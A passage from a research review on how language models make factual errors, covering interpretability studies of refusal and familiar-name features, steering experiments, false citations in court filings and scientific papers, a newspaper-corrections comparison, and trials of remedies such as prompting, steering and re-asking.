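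Measurements that played no part in the labelling are better checks. In Llama's middle layers, the representation of the subject was about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same size for associated errors. The team also measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on the model. Among the least viewed subjects, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most viewed, the figures were 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of errors on the least viewed subjects and nearly 30% on the most viewed.

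Popularity alone separates Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, so a probe that scores 0.91 may be detecting little more than that a name is obscure.

The dividing line between the two kinds of error is also somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must depend on the subject's name less than the average correct answer does, so some "unassociated" errors probably depend on it as much as those answers do. A weak dependence on the name also does not prove that the model never stored the fact, since it may have stored Brenda Johnston's birthplace and failed to retrieve it.

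### Training a model to refuse each kind

The same team trained Llama to refuse. One version learned from 1,000 unassociated errors, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left as they were. Another learned from associated errors in the same way. The team then tested both on new questions:

| Trained to refuse | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused | Correct answers refused |
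|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | not given in the text |

The version trained on unassociated errors was no more likely to refuse an associated error than a question it had been answering correctly. Even the version trained directly on associated errors refused only a third of them. According to the paper, this is because unassociated errors share a pattern inside the model that training can link to refusal, while each associated error resembles the recall of facts about its own subject.

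If the rates from the successful training held across all of Llama's answers, its accuracy on the questions it still answered would rise from 29% to about 51%, but it would lose nearly a third of its correct answers. Associated errors would also grow from 16% of all errors to about 43% of those remaining. Users would see fewer errors, but a larger share of them would concern well-known subjects and be hard to detect from the model's internal states.

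### A geometric taxonomy in a small model

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested a classification based on where a model's words lie among clusters of related words. It has three types, and Korun wrote 15 prompts to provoke each:

- **Drift:** with little context to go on, the model falls back on common, generic words. One prompt was simply "It is".
- **Wrong meaning:** the model commits to a coherent but mistaken reading. "The bank announced record levels of" could concern money or a river.
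- **Coverage gap:** the prompt combines ideas that the model almost certainly never met together, as in "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene".

The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, less than a sixtieth of Llama 3 8B's. It wrote 60 tokens after each prompt, and Korun repeated the procedure 20 times.

Coverage gaps differed from the other two types of error, drift and wrong meaning, which did not differ reliably from each other on any measure. Each token enters the network as a fixed vector, and these vectors were longer for words written after coverage-gap prompts. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of the 20 runs when compared with wrong-meaning prompts and in 13 when compared with drift prompts. In the last layer the pattern reversed. Coverage-gap vectors were the shortest in 19 runs, by about 3%, but the difference from either other type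 was significant in no more than 4.

The stronger result is less informative. A token's fixed list doesn't change with context, so the difference mainly shows that strange technical prompts lead to rarer words. The weaker result, from the last layer, is at least consistent with the smaller representations that accompany unassociated errors in Llama.

Studies of this kind can find too many significant results if they treat tokens as independent observations. In Korun's study, the 900 tokens in each group came from only 15 prompts, and tokens from the same passage resemble one another. Treating them as independent produced significant results 4 to 16 times as often as comparing prompts did. The 20 runs do not fully solve the problem, because they reuse the same 45 prompts.

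Korun also did not check that the prompts produced errors. GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is a good reading. The failure to separate drift from wrong meaning is therefore weak evidence about conflation, particularly in models many times larger.

### Recognising a name and declining to answer

A wrong candidate answer becomes a factual error only if the model gives it instead of declining to answer. Some models appear to have separate internal mechanisms that control whether they answer.

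In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for differences inside the model between names it knows and names it doesn't. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a representation into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

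Across all four subjects, one feature was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men* activated the first, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men* activated the second.

The team then used steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs to change its answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma refuse almost every question. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a fictitious player it had previously declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in larger models. The added activity was also about twice the size of the representation it altered, which is far from normal operation.

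The unknown-name feature also reduced attention from the last position to the name, even for names the model knew. This interferes with the second step of recall and suggests one way a retrieval failure could arise. A model might have stored facts about an obscure chemist, but if the feature activates on her name anyway, too little information may reach the last position for the model to answer. Ferrando and colleagues produced the effect by steering, so it is not known how often it causes errors in ordinary use. Their labels cannot show this either, because a name counts as unknown if the model has stored facts about it but cannot recall them.

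Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude declined, because the name was invented and did not suppress the default. Michael Jordan's name did suppress it, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the familiar-name features in the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

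This explains an error Claude made when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is famous but not by Karpathy. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. Claude apparently recognised Karpathy without being able to recall a paper, and the recognition was enough to turn off the refusal. Karpathy's link with deep learning then made a well-known paper in that field a likely guess. The reason Claude answered at all was different from the reason it named this paper, so calling the error either a fabrication or a conflation would describe only half of it.

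Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline to name Michael Jordan's sport, so other parts of the model must contribute. A later note on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes such research, reports that telling Claude to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features on a question it could otherwise answer. These features evidently respond to the role a model is playing as well as to what it has stored.

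### A feature for refusing but none for being wrong

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for an internal mark of error itself. Kazei uses "confabulation" for any confident wrong answer, which is much broader than the clinical meaning. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, which got 235 right, got 402 wrong and declined to answer 147.

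Kazei's main precaution was to compare each probe with classifiers given only the question and its labels, such as its subject and expected difficulty. A probe that seems to detect self-knowledge may only be detecting that the question mentions a recent year. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points at telling refusals from wrong answers, but by at most about 3 points at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is within the noise.

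One feature was active in every refusal. When Kazei strengthened it on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, all 30 replies were set to begin with a word such as "As", the usual start of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Only about a third of such replies ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words had the same effect. Weakening the feature turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers correct. The feature therefore controls how a reply opens and has little influence on whether the model has the fact.

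Kazei searched 32,768 features and found none that marked wrong answers in general. The features most typical of errors concerned the topic or the phrasing. This suggests that Qwen gives wrong answers through its normal process when it lacks the fact it needs. The search covered one point in one small model, and the features reproduced only about half of the variation in its activity, so a mark of error could still exist elsewhere.

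Qwen's default is also the opposite of Gemma's and Claude's. It answers unless something prompts it to decline, and all 147 of its refusals concerned events that Kazei classed as later than Qwen's training data. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. If that is right, no single explanation of why models fail to abstain will fit them all.

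Llama also differed in that a probe for right and wrong answers beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 and 21.3 points on two public sets of trivia questions. Most of that advantage remained after Kazei removed the refusals. Meta had trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal. The probe's success is compatible with the finding that associated errors in Llama 3 8B look like recall, because Kazei did not separate the two kinds of error, and the probe may have succeeded mainly on the unassociated ones. Ferrando and colleagues likewise found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active in text about undisclosed causes and unannounced plans, so it seems to represent uncertainty, which accompanies only some errors.

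Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, reach a different conclusion about Gemma 2 9B. They argue that a small number of features drive its errors, and they build a detector from the top 100 of 131,072. They score each feature by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

score = feature's activity × (its push towards the wrong token − its push towards the right token)

A feature that links Obama with Chicago would score highly on the question about his birthplace, but it would also help the model correctly answer where he taught law. A high score therefore identifies what produced a particular wrong answer rather than a general sign of error. Chen and colleagues also train a single detector for all kinds of error, so their results do not test whether the kinds differ.

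### Registering a problem and answering anyway

A model might detect that it cannot answer and still produce an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied this with 313 mathematical problems and 1,102 altered versions made unsolvable by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. One altered problem was to count the licence plates that have two different letters, with the added condition that the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B worked through it step by step and answered 1,170.

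The team trained two probes on each of seven models. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the "verbalisation" probe predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable in its response. On the licence plates, the knowledge probe indicated "unsolvable" while the verbalisation probe indicated "solvable". Across the models, the knowledge probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalisation probes 0.83 to 0.94. The two kinds of probe used partly different aspects of the models' internal activity.

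When models invented a solution instead of abstaining, the verbalisation probe's reading changed more than the knowledge probe's. The researchers conclude that fabrication affects what a model says more than what it registers internally. Prompts had a similar effect. When the prompt warned Gemma 4 31B that a problem was probably unsolvable, only the verbalisation reading changed in 55.2% of cases, and only the knowledge reading changed in 8.4%.

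Much of this follows from how the team trained the probes. They trained the verbalisation probe to separate invented solutions from abstentions on unsolvable problems, so its reading was bound to differ between them. They trained the knowledge probe to give the same reading for a problem under every prompt, since a prompt does not change whether the problem has a solution. "Knowledge" is also too strong a label, because the contradiction is in the text and a probe could find traces of it that the model never uses.

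Steering is a fairer test, and its results were mixed. In Qwen3 4B, strengthening the two directions together made the model abstain on more unsolvable problems. When applied everywhere, the same kind of steering also made it abstain on about 60–80% of solvable problems, up from 1%. Steering only when the knowledge probe indicated "unsolvable" avoided most of that damage, which shows that the probe's readings were useful. But in Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the probe readings without changing how often the models abstained. The gap between registering that a problem is unsolvable and saying so may therefore cause fabrication in some models and only accompany it in others. The evidence is also limited to mathematics problems, which contain everything needed to tell that they are unsolvable, while a question about the year of Hodgkin's prize contains no such clue.

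### Which human distinctions survive

The distinction between lacking a memory and being misled by one has the best support. Unassociated errors differ from associated ones in the popularity of their subjects and in the size of the subject's representation, and the researchers used neither measure to define the two kinds. Associated errors also fit the source-monitoring account of human memory, in which a false memory can be hard to tell from a true one, since the detectors had trouble telling these errors from correct answers.

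Conflation is a narrower idea than association, though. A model might date Dorothy Hodgkin's Nobel Prize to 1963, the year Maria Goeppert Mayer won hers. Blocking attention from Hodgkin's name would show whether the date depended on that name, but only changing the training data could show that the date came from Goeppert Mayer.

No one has yet tested whether forgetting a fact looks different inside the model from being temporarily unable to recall it. An encoding failure and a retrieval failure could both leave the answer only weakly dependent on the name. A researcher could separate them by running a passage test like the one Calderon and colleagues used, then comparing the model's internal activity on facts that passed and facts that failed.

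Researchers have not found a distinct internal state for fabrication. They can identify the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer, and a model seems to fabricate when that mechanism stays off and no fact is available. Turner and Coltheart's view of human confabulation is similar, since it also separates producing an idea from the check that should reject it. The parallel is reasonable for Claude and Gemma, where a familiar name can switch the refusal off, but weaker for Qwen, whose refusals seem to depend mostly on whether a question concerns recent events.

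These measurements give little support to Reason's distinction between mistakes and violations. A violation requires a decision to break a rule as well as knowledge of the breach, and none of the measurements identifies such a decision. This is true even when a probe indicates "unsolvable" while the model invents a solution, which may look like a knowing breach.

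## Errors found in real use, and whether they can be classified from the text

Researchers need a model's weights to examine its internal workings, but a judge or journal editor who finds a false citation usually has only the finished text. Courts and journals still hold some of the best records of factual errors in everyday use, because readers can look up citations.

### False citations in court

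*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions, mostly ones in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI model. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started it in April 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated these too, and they contained more false citations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

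*Varghese* is a wholly invented source. Other false citations name a real source but get its details wrong. In one Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Others identify a real source correctly but misstate what it contains. One litigant attributed a line about "bad-faith litigation conduct" to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision that does not include it. A lawyer cited another real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a point about defamation that the court never made. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collects these examples from real filings.

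Wholly invented citations were the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). They are also the easiest to catch, so the ranking may partly reflect which errors courts notice. A clerk can search for a case in a minute, but has to read the opinion to check whether a lawyer has misdescribed it.

The number of cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Only 117 had been recorded for the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, but the evidence on models is mixed. Liu and colleagues had eight successive versions of the default free ChatGPT model write 92 legal documents each. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were false. The rate fell to 1.23%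 with a GPT-4o version from mid-2024 and rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Citing more obscure cases does not explain the rise, because the GPT-4o versions cited the least famous cases.

Models released since GPT-5.1 may be better, or lawyers may be checking more carefully. The errors may also have become harder to notice. In February 2026 a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

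### False references in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for titles that they could not find in any database. Some references failed this test even before ChatGPT existed, because of odd formatting or sources that databases do not cover, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025 this increase ranged from 0.21% of references in an archive of biology preprints to 1.91% in SSRN, an archive for social science, law and the humanities. They estimate that the four archives they studied took in 146,932 invented references in 2025.

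The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, which suggests that authors accepted a few bad suggestions along with many good ones. Journals removed few of them. When the team traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

This method misses references that alter other details of a real paper, because the title still matches. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 false references in 14 papers on computing education. One gave the title and venue of a real paper but got every author wrong. The people it listed were all prominent in the field, but they had not written any paper together that year.

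Some studies of models would count such a reference as correct. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and scored each out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The pass mark was 80, so a reference with the right title and year passed even if every author was wrong. The rates of false references, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, therefore mainly reflect titles that do not exist or that the model badly garbled.

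All ten models made more errors when asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones, which fits the evidence that models have more trouble with facts that are rare in their training data. (The paper gives overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0% for the two, but these are too high to fit its figures for the individual models.)

References with only one wrong detail are probably undercounted as well. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 false references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds were entirely made up, and all 100 had several wrong fields. But a single wrong year, such as 1963 for Dorothy Hodgkin's 1964 prize, looks like an ordinary typing mistake, so anyone collecting AI errors would tend to leave it out.

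The invented references contain one hint about how models fill gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in them were less likely than usual to match any real researcher, but those who did match had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This fits Reason's principle of under-specification. However, a famous name could have displaced the correct name that the model had stored, or it could have been a good guess by a model that had stored no name.

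### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

A false claim can have an accurate reference, and the author of the cited paper is well placed to notice the error. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used such judgments to build a classification in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Their system searched a set of papers for relevant sentences and passed them to Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model. Two scientists on the team asked the system 68 questions about their own papers and commented on each answer.

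The team sorted the comments into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures. Ten other scientists then questioned the system about their own papers. They commented freely before going through a checklist based on the classification.

All ten scientists noticed without help that the model had misinterpreted their work. Only one noticed false citation details, such as wrong authors or journals, and only because the model had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. The number of errors collected therefore depends on what the readers were looking for, even when they know the subject better than anyone.

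The classification distinguishes two ways of mixing up papers. In "reference confusion", the model cites the wrong paper for a piece of content, for example by giving the wrong year. In "source confusion", it attributes one paper's details to another, for example by describing a technique from one paper as part of another's experiment. Source confusion is conflation as defined here, and the supplied papers show where the borrowed detail came from.

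Other errors are harder to trace. When a scientist asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded the abbreviation as "boundary value problem", but it stood for "blade vortex interaction". "Boundary value problem" is a standard term in mathematics, so a common phrase may have displaced a rare one, but the model may also have guessed.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose an open system so that they could inspect each part and check whether the search had failed to find a passage, the model had added something from its stored knowledge, or the model had misread the text it was given. They could not have told these apart in a closed commercial product. They left system failures off the checklist because the scientists would have needed technical knowledge of language models to identify them.

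### What a newspaper corrects

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* provides a comparison with people. It sorts 234 corrections that Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, published between 2020 and 2023 into 11 categories:

| Error | Corrections | Printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 57 | Washington State | Oregon State |
| Wrong phrase | 30 | imposed sanctions on Deloitte | criticized KPMG |
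| Wrong number | 29 | 30 million yen | 35 million yen |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 | June 2021 |
| Wrong characters with the right sound | 23 | 本田 (Honda) | 本多 (Honda) |
| Related term | 18 | sales | operating profit |
| Wrong order of magnitude | 15 | two tons | 20,000 tons |
| Opposite term | 14 | youth employment | youth unemployment |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | per barrel | per gallon |
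| Other wrong word | 9 | proposed a budget | expected to propose one |
| Grammatical error | 4 | 11th 1st | November 1st |

Models also often get names and numbers wrong. But errors of sound, magnitude and unit made up 49 of the 234 corrections (21%) and only one of the 620 false model answers that the researchers examined. The comparison is rough, because the model answers were replies to questions rather than articles, and 375 of them came from a collection of deliberately induced errors.

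The way Japanese is typed gives good reason to expect the difference in same-sound errors, though. A Japanese writer usually types the sound of a name and picks from the characters that the software offers. Picking the wrong ones gives a different name with the same pronunciation. A model that generates the characters directly has no such step. Same-sound errors are therefore a rare case in which the form of an error is good evidence of its cause.

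None of the 11 categories covers invented sources. People occasionally invent them too, and Liu and colleagues point to a made-up case in a US court record from 2009. But a person who invents a court decision, complete with quotations, will normally know that it is false, which Reason would call a violation. A model can produce the same document without any evidence that it intended to deceive, so the human act that most resembles the model's error is a poor guide to its cause.

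### One false reference, three possible causes

Lawyers already have several sets of labels for false citations. The legal database Lexis plans to mark each one as a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real citation, a fictional quotation or a fictional holding, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These labels describe the form of the error, which is what someone checking a citation needs to know.

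Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* includes a label that seems to go further, "conflated authorities", for citations that merge parts of several real cases. The label may not fit *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Its name resembles that of a real 2008 case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, but the two have nothing else in common, and the resemblance could be a coincidence.

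The computing education paper with the wrong authors is a simpler example, because the right answer is known. Each of the three proposed mechanisms could have produced the reference:

| Mechanism | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | The model had stored the real authors, but the request did not bring them out | The same model names them when given surrounding text that does not reveal them |
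| Conflation | The names came from other papers | The wrong names change if an experimenter changes the authors of those papers in the training text |
| Fabrication | The model had stored no authors for the paper, but a reference has to list some | Surrounding text does not bring out the real authors, and the model omits the names if it is free to |

The reference gives only weak evidence of which kind of error this is. The listed authors are prominent, which is consistent with conflation, but guessing prominent names would also be a good strategy for a model with no information. These authors published nothing together in 2023, so the model cannot have copied the whole list from another paper of that year, though it could have combined names from several papers.

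The model may have got the title wrong rather than the authors. The authors come before the title in the reference, and if the model wrote it in that order, it may have chosen the names first and then added the title of someone else's paper.

The most useful extra test would be a passage test like the one Calderon and colleagues used. It would help to show whether the model had stored the real authors' names, but not where the wrong names came from. An easier first check would be to ask for the reference again in different words.

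Pressure is no easier to identify from the text. Naser also asked the ten models questions on the same topics without requesting references, and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that prompts induce false citations and that models have no intrinsic tendency to produce them. But these answers contained no citations that could be false, so they show that a request is usually necessary for a false citation. They do not show whether the model then invents a source or misremembers one.

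### Missing models, edited text and surviving errors

Investigators can no longer test most false citations from real use, because nobody recorded which model produced them. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 587 entries involving US lawyers in Charlotin's database. In 466 of them (79%), the field for the AI tool reads "Implied" or "Unidentified". To test a citation, an investigator would also need the prompt, any documents the model was given, and access to the same version of the model.

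People may also edit a model's text before anyone else sees it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, one side complained of invented quotations in a brief, and the lawyer who filed it admitted revising it with an AI tool without checking the citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Most schemes for classifying legal errors would count this as a false quotation before the edit and a misrepresented case after it, although the model's original error was the same.

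Checking also changes the mix of errors. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* describes a study in which students solved mathematical problems while a researcher recorded their work. About six in ten of their errors were failures of execution, such as faulty arithmetic. The students caught 83% of these, so they made up only 29% of the remaining errors. Skipped steps were 9% of all the errors made, but the students caught none of them, so they also made up 29% of the remaining errors.

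Someone who saw only the finished answers would have concluded that skipped steps and faulty execution were equally common. Court filings and published papers have the same limitation, because they contain only the errors their authors missed. The databases contain only those missed errors that someone else found.

*Thinking is Bad* also points out that researchers developed Rasmussen's levels by watching skilled people work, and that they usually have to hear a person think aloud to know whether she is following a rule or reasoning from general knowledge. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, so it can't reliably fill this role, and a court filing doesn't include it anyway.

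### Agreement between coders

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* suggests that people who sort errors independently should aim for at least 90% agreement, though about 70% may do in exploratory work. These percentages can flatter a classification in which one label is very common. A fairer measure is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each label 90% of false citations "invented" and the rest "altered". If they assigned the labels at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the citations. Observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Because invented citations dominate the court records, raw agreement on them would be easy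 to achieve and would show little.

Agreement on how to classify model errors varies. It was almost complete when Garg and colleagues could read everything an assistant had saved. Martin-Boyle and colleagues worked mainly from the answers. Before they settled on a common scheme, the scientists and the model developer had used 49 different codes between them, and only 20 of these overlapped. The developer focused on how the model extracted information, while the scientists paid more attention to scholarly quality. This shows that people with different training do not arrive at the same categories on their own, though it does not measure agreement on individual errors. The Nikkei study has no measure of agreement for its corrections, since one researcher sorted them and the whole team then refined the categories.

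The two researchers who devised the spreadsheet classification tested it on 209 errors that people had made while building spreadsheets. They each sorted the errors into mechanical errors, logic errors and omissions, and agreed about 99% of the time. This is impressive, although they should find their own categories easier to apply than others would.

The two researchers disagreed only about an error that appeared in three spreadsheets, where people had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher considered it an error of logic and the other a mechanical one. In Reason's terms, they could not tell whether it was a mistake or a slip, because a person who believed that expenses should be added would have left the same formula in the cell as one who typed a plus sign by accident.

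## Whether the kind of error predicts which remedy works

The text alone seldom shows what caused an error, but anyone with access to the model can try the same remedy on different kinds of error and compare the results. Most trials so far compare errors on facts a model has learned with errors on facts it hasn't, which is close to the distinction between retrieval failure and encoding failure. These trials give little evidence about conflation.

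### Known and unknown facts

In an early trial, reported in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt. They first sorted facts into known and unknown for each model by asking Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each trivia question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was, and set aside the few in between.

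They then provoked errors on the known facts by adding text to the prompt. The mildest addition asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses. With it, Llama named the "Arctic fox" as the national animal of Greenland instead of its usual answer, "polar bear". The harshest addition was a set of other questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. Depending on the addition, the models got 4–24% of the known facts wrong.

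The remedy was an additional sentence telling the model to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts but only 0.8–3.2% of those on unknown facts.

Much of this gap follows from how the team chose the questions. The models had answered the known questions correctly six times out of six without the added text, so deleting that text should have corrected nearly all of these errors. The trial shows that a better prompt rarely makes up for a missing fact, but it is weaker evidence that prompts correct retrieval failures in ordinary use.

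Steering is a fairer test, because the researchers did not use it to sort the facts. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted facts for the same three models in the same way. They recorded the activity of 48 attention heads, the ones that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and averaged it over right answers (*F*) and over wrong answers (*H*). While the model answered new questions, they shifted its activity:

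new activity = old activity + *α*(*F* − *H*)

where *α* sets the strength of the push. Steering adds no facts, so the team expected it to help only where the model had already stored the answer. On one set of questions it corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts and 5–7% of errors on unknown ones. The overall limits that the paper gives are 22% and 8%.

The difference is large and appeared in all three models. However, the errors on known facts were again provoked and the errors on unknown facts were not, which the team calls a main limitation. Steering also corrected some errors on unknown facts, which suggests that six attempts fail to reveal some stored facts or that steering improves guesses. Steering left about four in five errors on known facts uncorrected, so the kind of error predicts where steering will fail better than it predicts where steering will succeed.

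A diagnosis made on one model may not apply to another. Among facts that two models had both learned, they mostly got different ones wrong. The overlap between their errors was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical errors.

### Confident errors on known facts

*HACK* also divides errors by how certain the model is:

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the fact** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
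| **Does not know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A model would show certainty misalignment if it always gave 1964 for Dorothy Hodgkin's Nobel Prize when asked plainly, but gave 1963 with high confidence when the request came in a longer, chattier prompt. The team measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and how much the meaning varied between sampled answers. Between 9% and 43% of errors on facts the model knew were made with high confidence, depending on the measure, the model and the questions.

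*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, put the figure at 10–40%. One of its prompts imitated a child asking for help with a school project. In both studies, the confident errors recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. On one set of questions in *HACK*, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 13–41%, compared with 4–14% for random samples of errors of the same size.

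The researchers then tried three ways to reduce these errors. Prompts, such as one asking the model to reflect on its answer, did worst on the confident errors. Abstaining when the model was unsure did somewhat better, and a probe on its internal activity did best. The uncertainty methods were almost bound to do poorly, since they rely on signs of doubt that these errors lack. The prompts' poor results are more informative because they don't follow from the definition of these errors. They suggest that knowing a fact is stored in the model is not enough to choose a prompt as the remedy.

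### Asking the question again

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Kim, Gal and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether the kind of error predicts the remedy. It uses errors that models make without provocation, and sorts them by asking again:

1. Ask the original question, and keep it if the answer is wrong.
2. Ask it again in 30 rewordings, each with three instructions to answer briefly and five decoding settings, or 450 combinations.
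3. If any answer is right, the error is recoverable. The paper calls this a semantic illusion, after the question about Moses and the Ark.
4. If no answer is right but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, label the case "expressed uncertainty".
5. If every answer is wrong and confident, the error is persistent. The paper calls this a confabulation, which is not the clinical sense of the word.

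Labels from ten rewordings agreed well with those from all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8, so the full set of 450 combinations is unnecessary. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend about ten rewordings, with the software always taking the most probable token or sampling at a low temperature. More rewordings can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

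Of the errors that two small models made, 62% were recoverable, 36% were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The team then added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and the shares became 64%, 4% and 32%. Most of the persistent errors were relabelled as expressed uncertainty because the models admitted doubt about them at least once. One admission in hundreds of attempts is enough for this label, so the change doesn't show that the models would abstain reliably.

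The test for recoverable errors is just as lenient. On a typical recoverable question, only 17% of the rewordings got the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama. Some of those answers may be lucky. A model that knew only roughly when Hodgkin won her prize, and picked at random from ten years including 1964, would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of giving the right year at least once in ten independent attempts. The researchers checked that the rewordings did not generally make the right answer more probable, which argues against the rewordings having hinted at it. That check does not rule out lucky guesses, so a recoverable error is not always a retrieval failure.

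### Fourteen methods on two kinds of error

Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each method received only the original question. Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty, and their average results were as follows:

| | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors | 62% | 36% | 2% |
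| Errors that the methods missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors that they corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0% |

The methods detected recoverable and persistent errors about equally often, but corrected recoverable ones more than seven times as often.

Of 1,000 errors in these proportions, 620 would be recoverable and 360 persistent. The methods would detect about 399 of the recoverable errors and correct 29.5% of those, or about 118. They would detect about 237 of the persistent errors and correct 3.9% of those, or about 9. Recoverable errors would therefore account for about 118 of the 127 corrections.

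The example is approximate because it multiplies averages. If the methods that detect the most errors correct the fewest, the true total is lower. The methods that correct answers missed only 27.9% of recoverable errors on average, and using that figure would raise the total from 118 to about 132. The methods also differ so much that these averages poorly predict the result of any single one.

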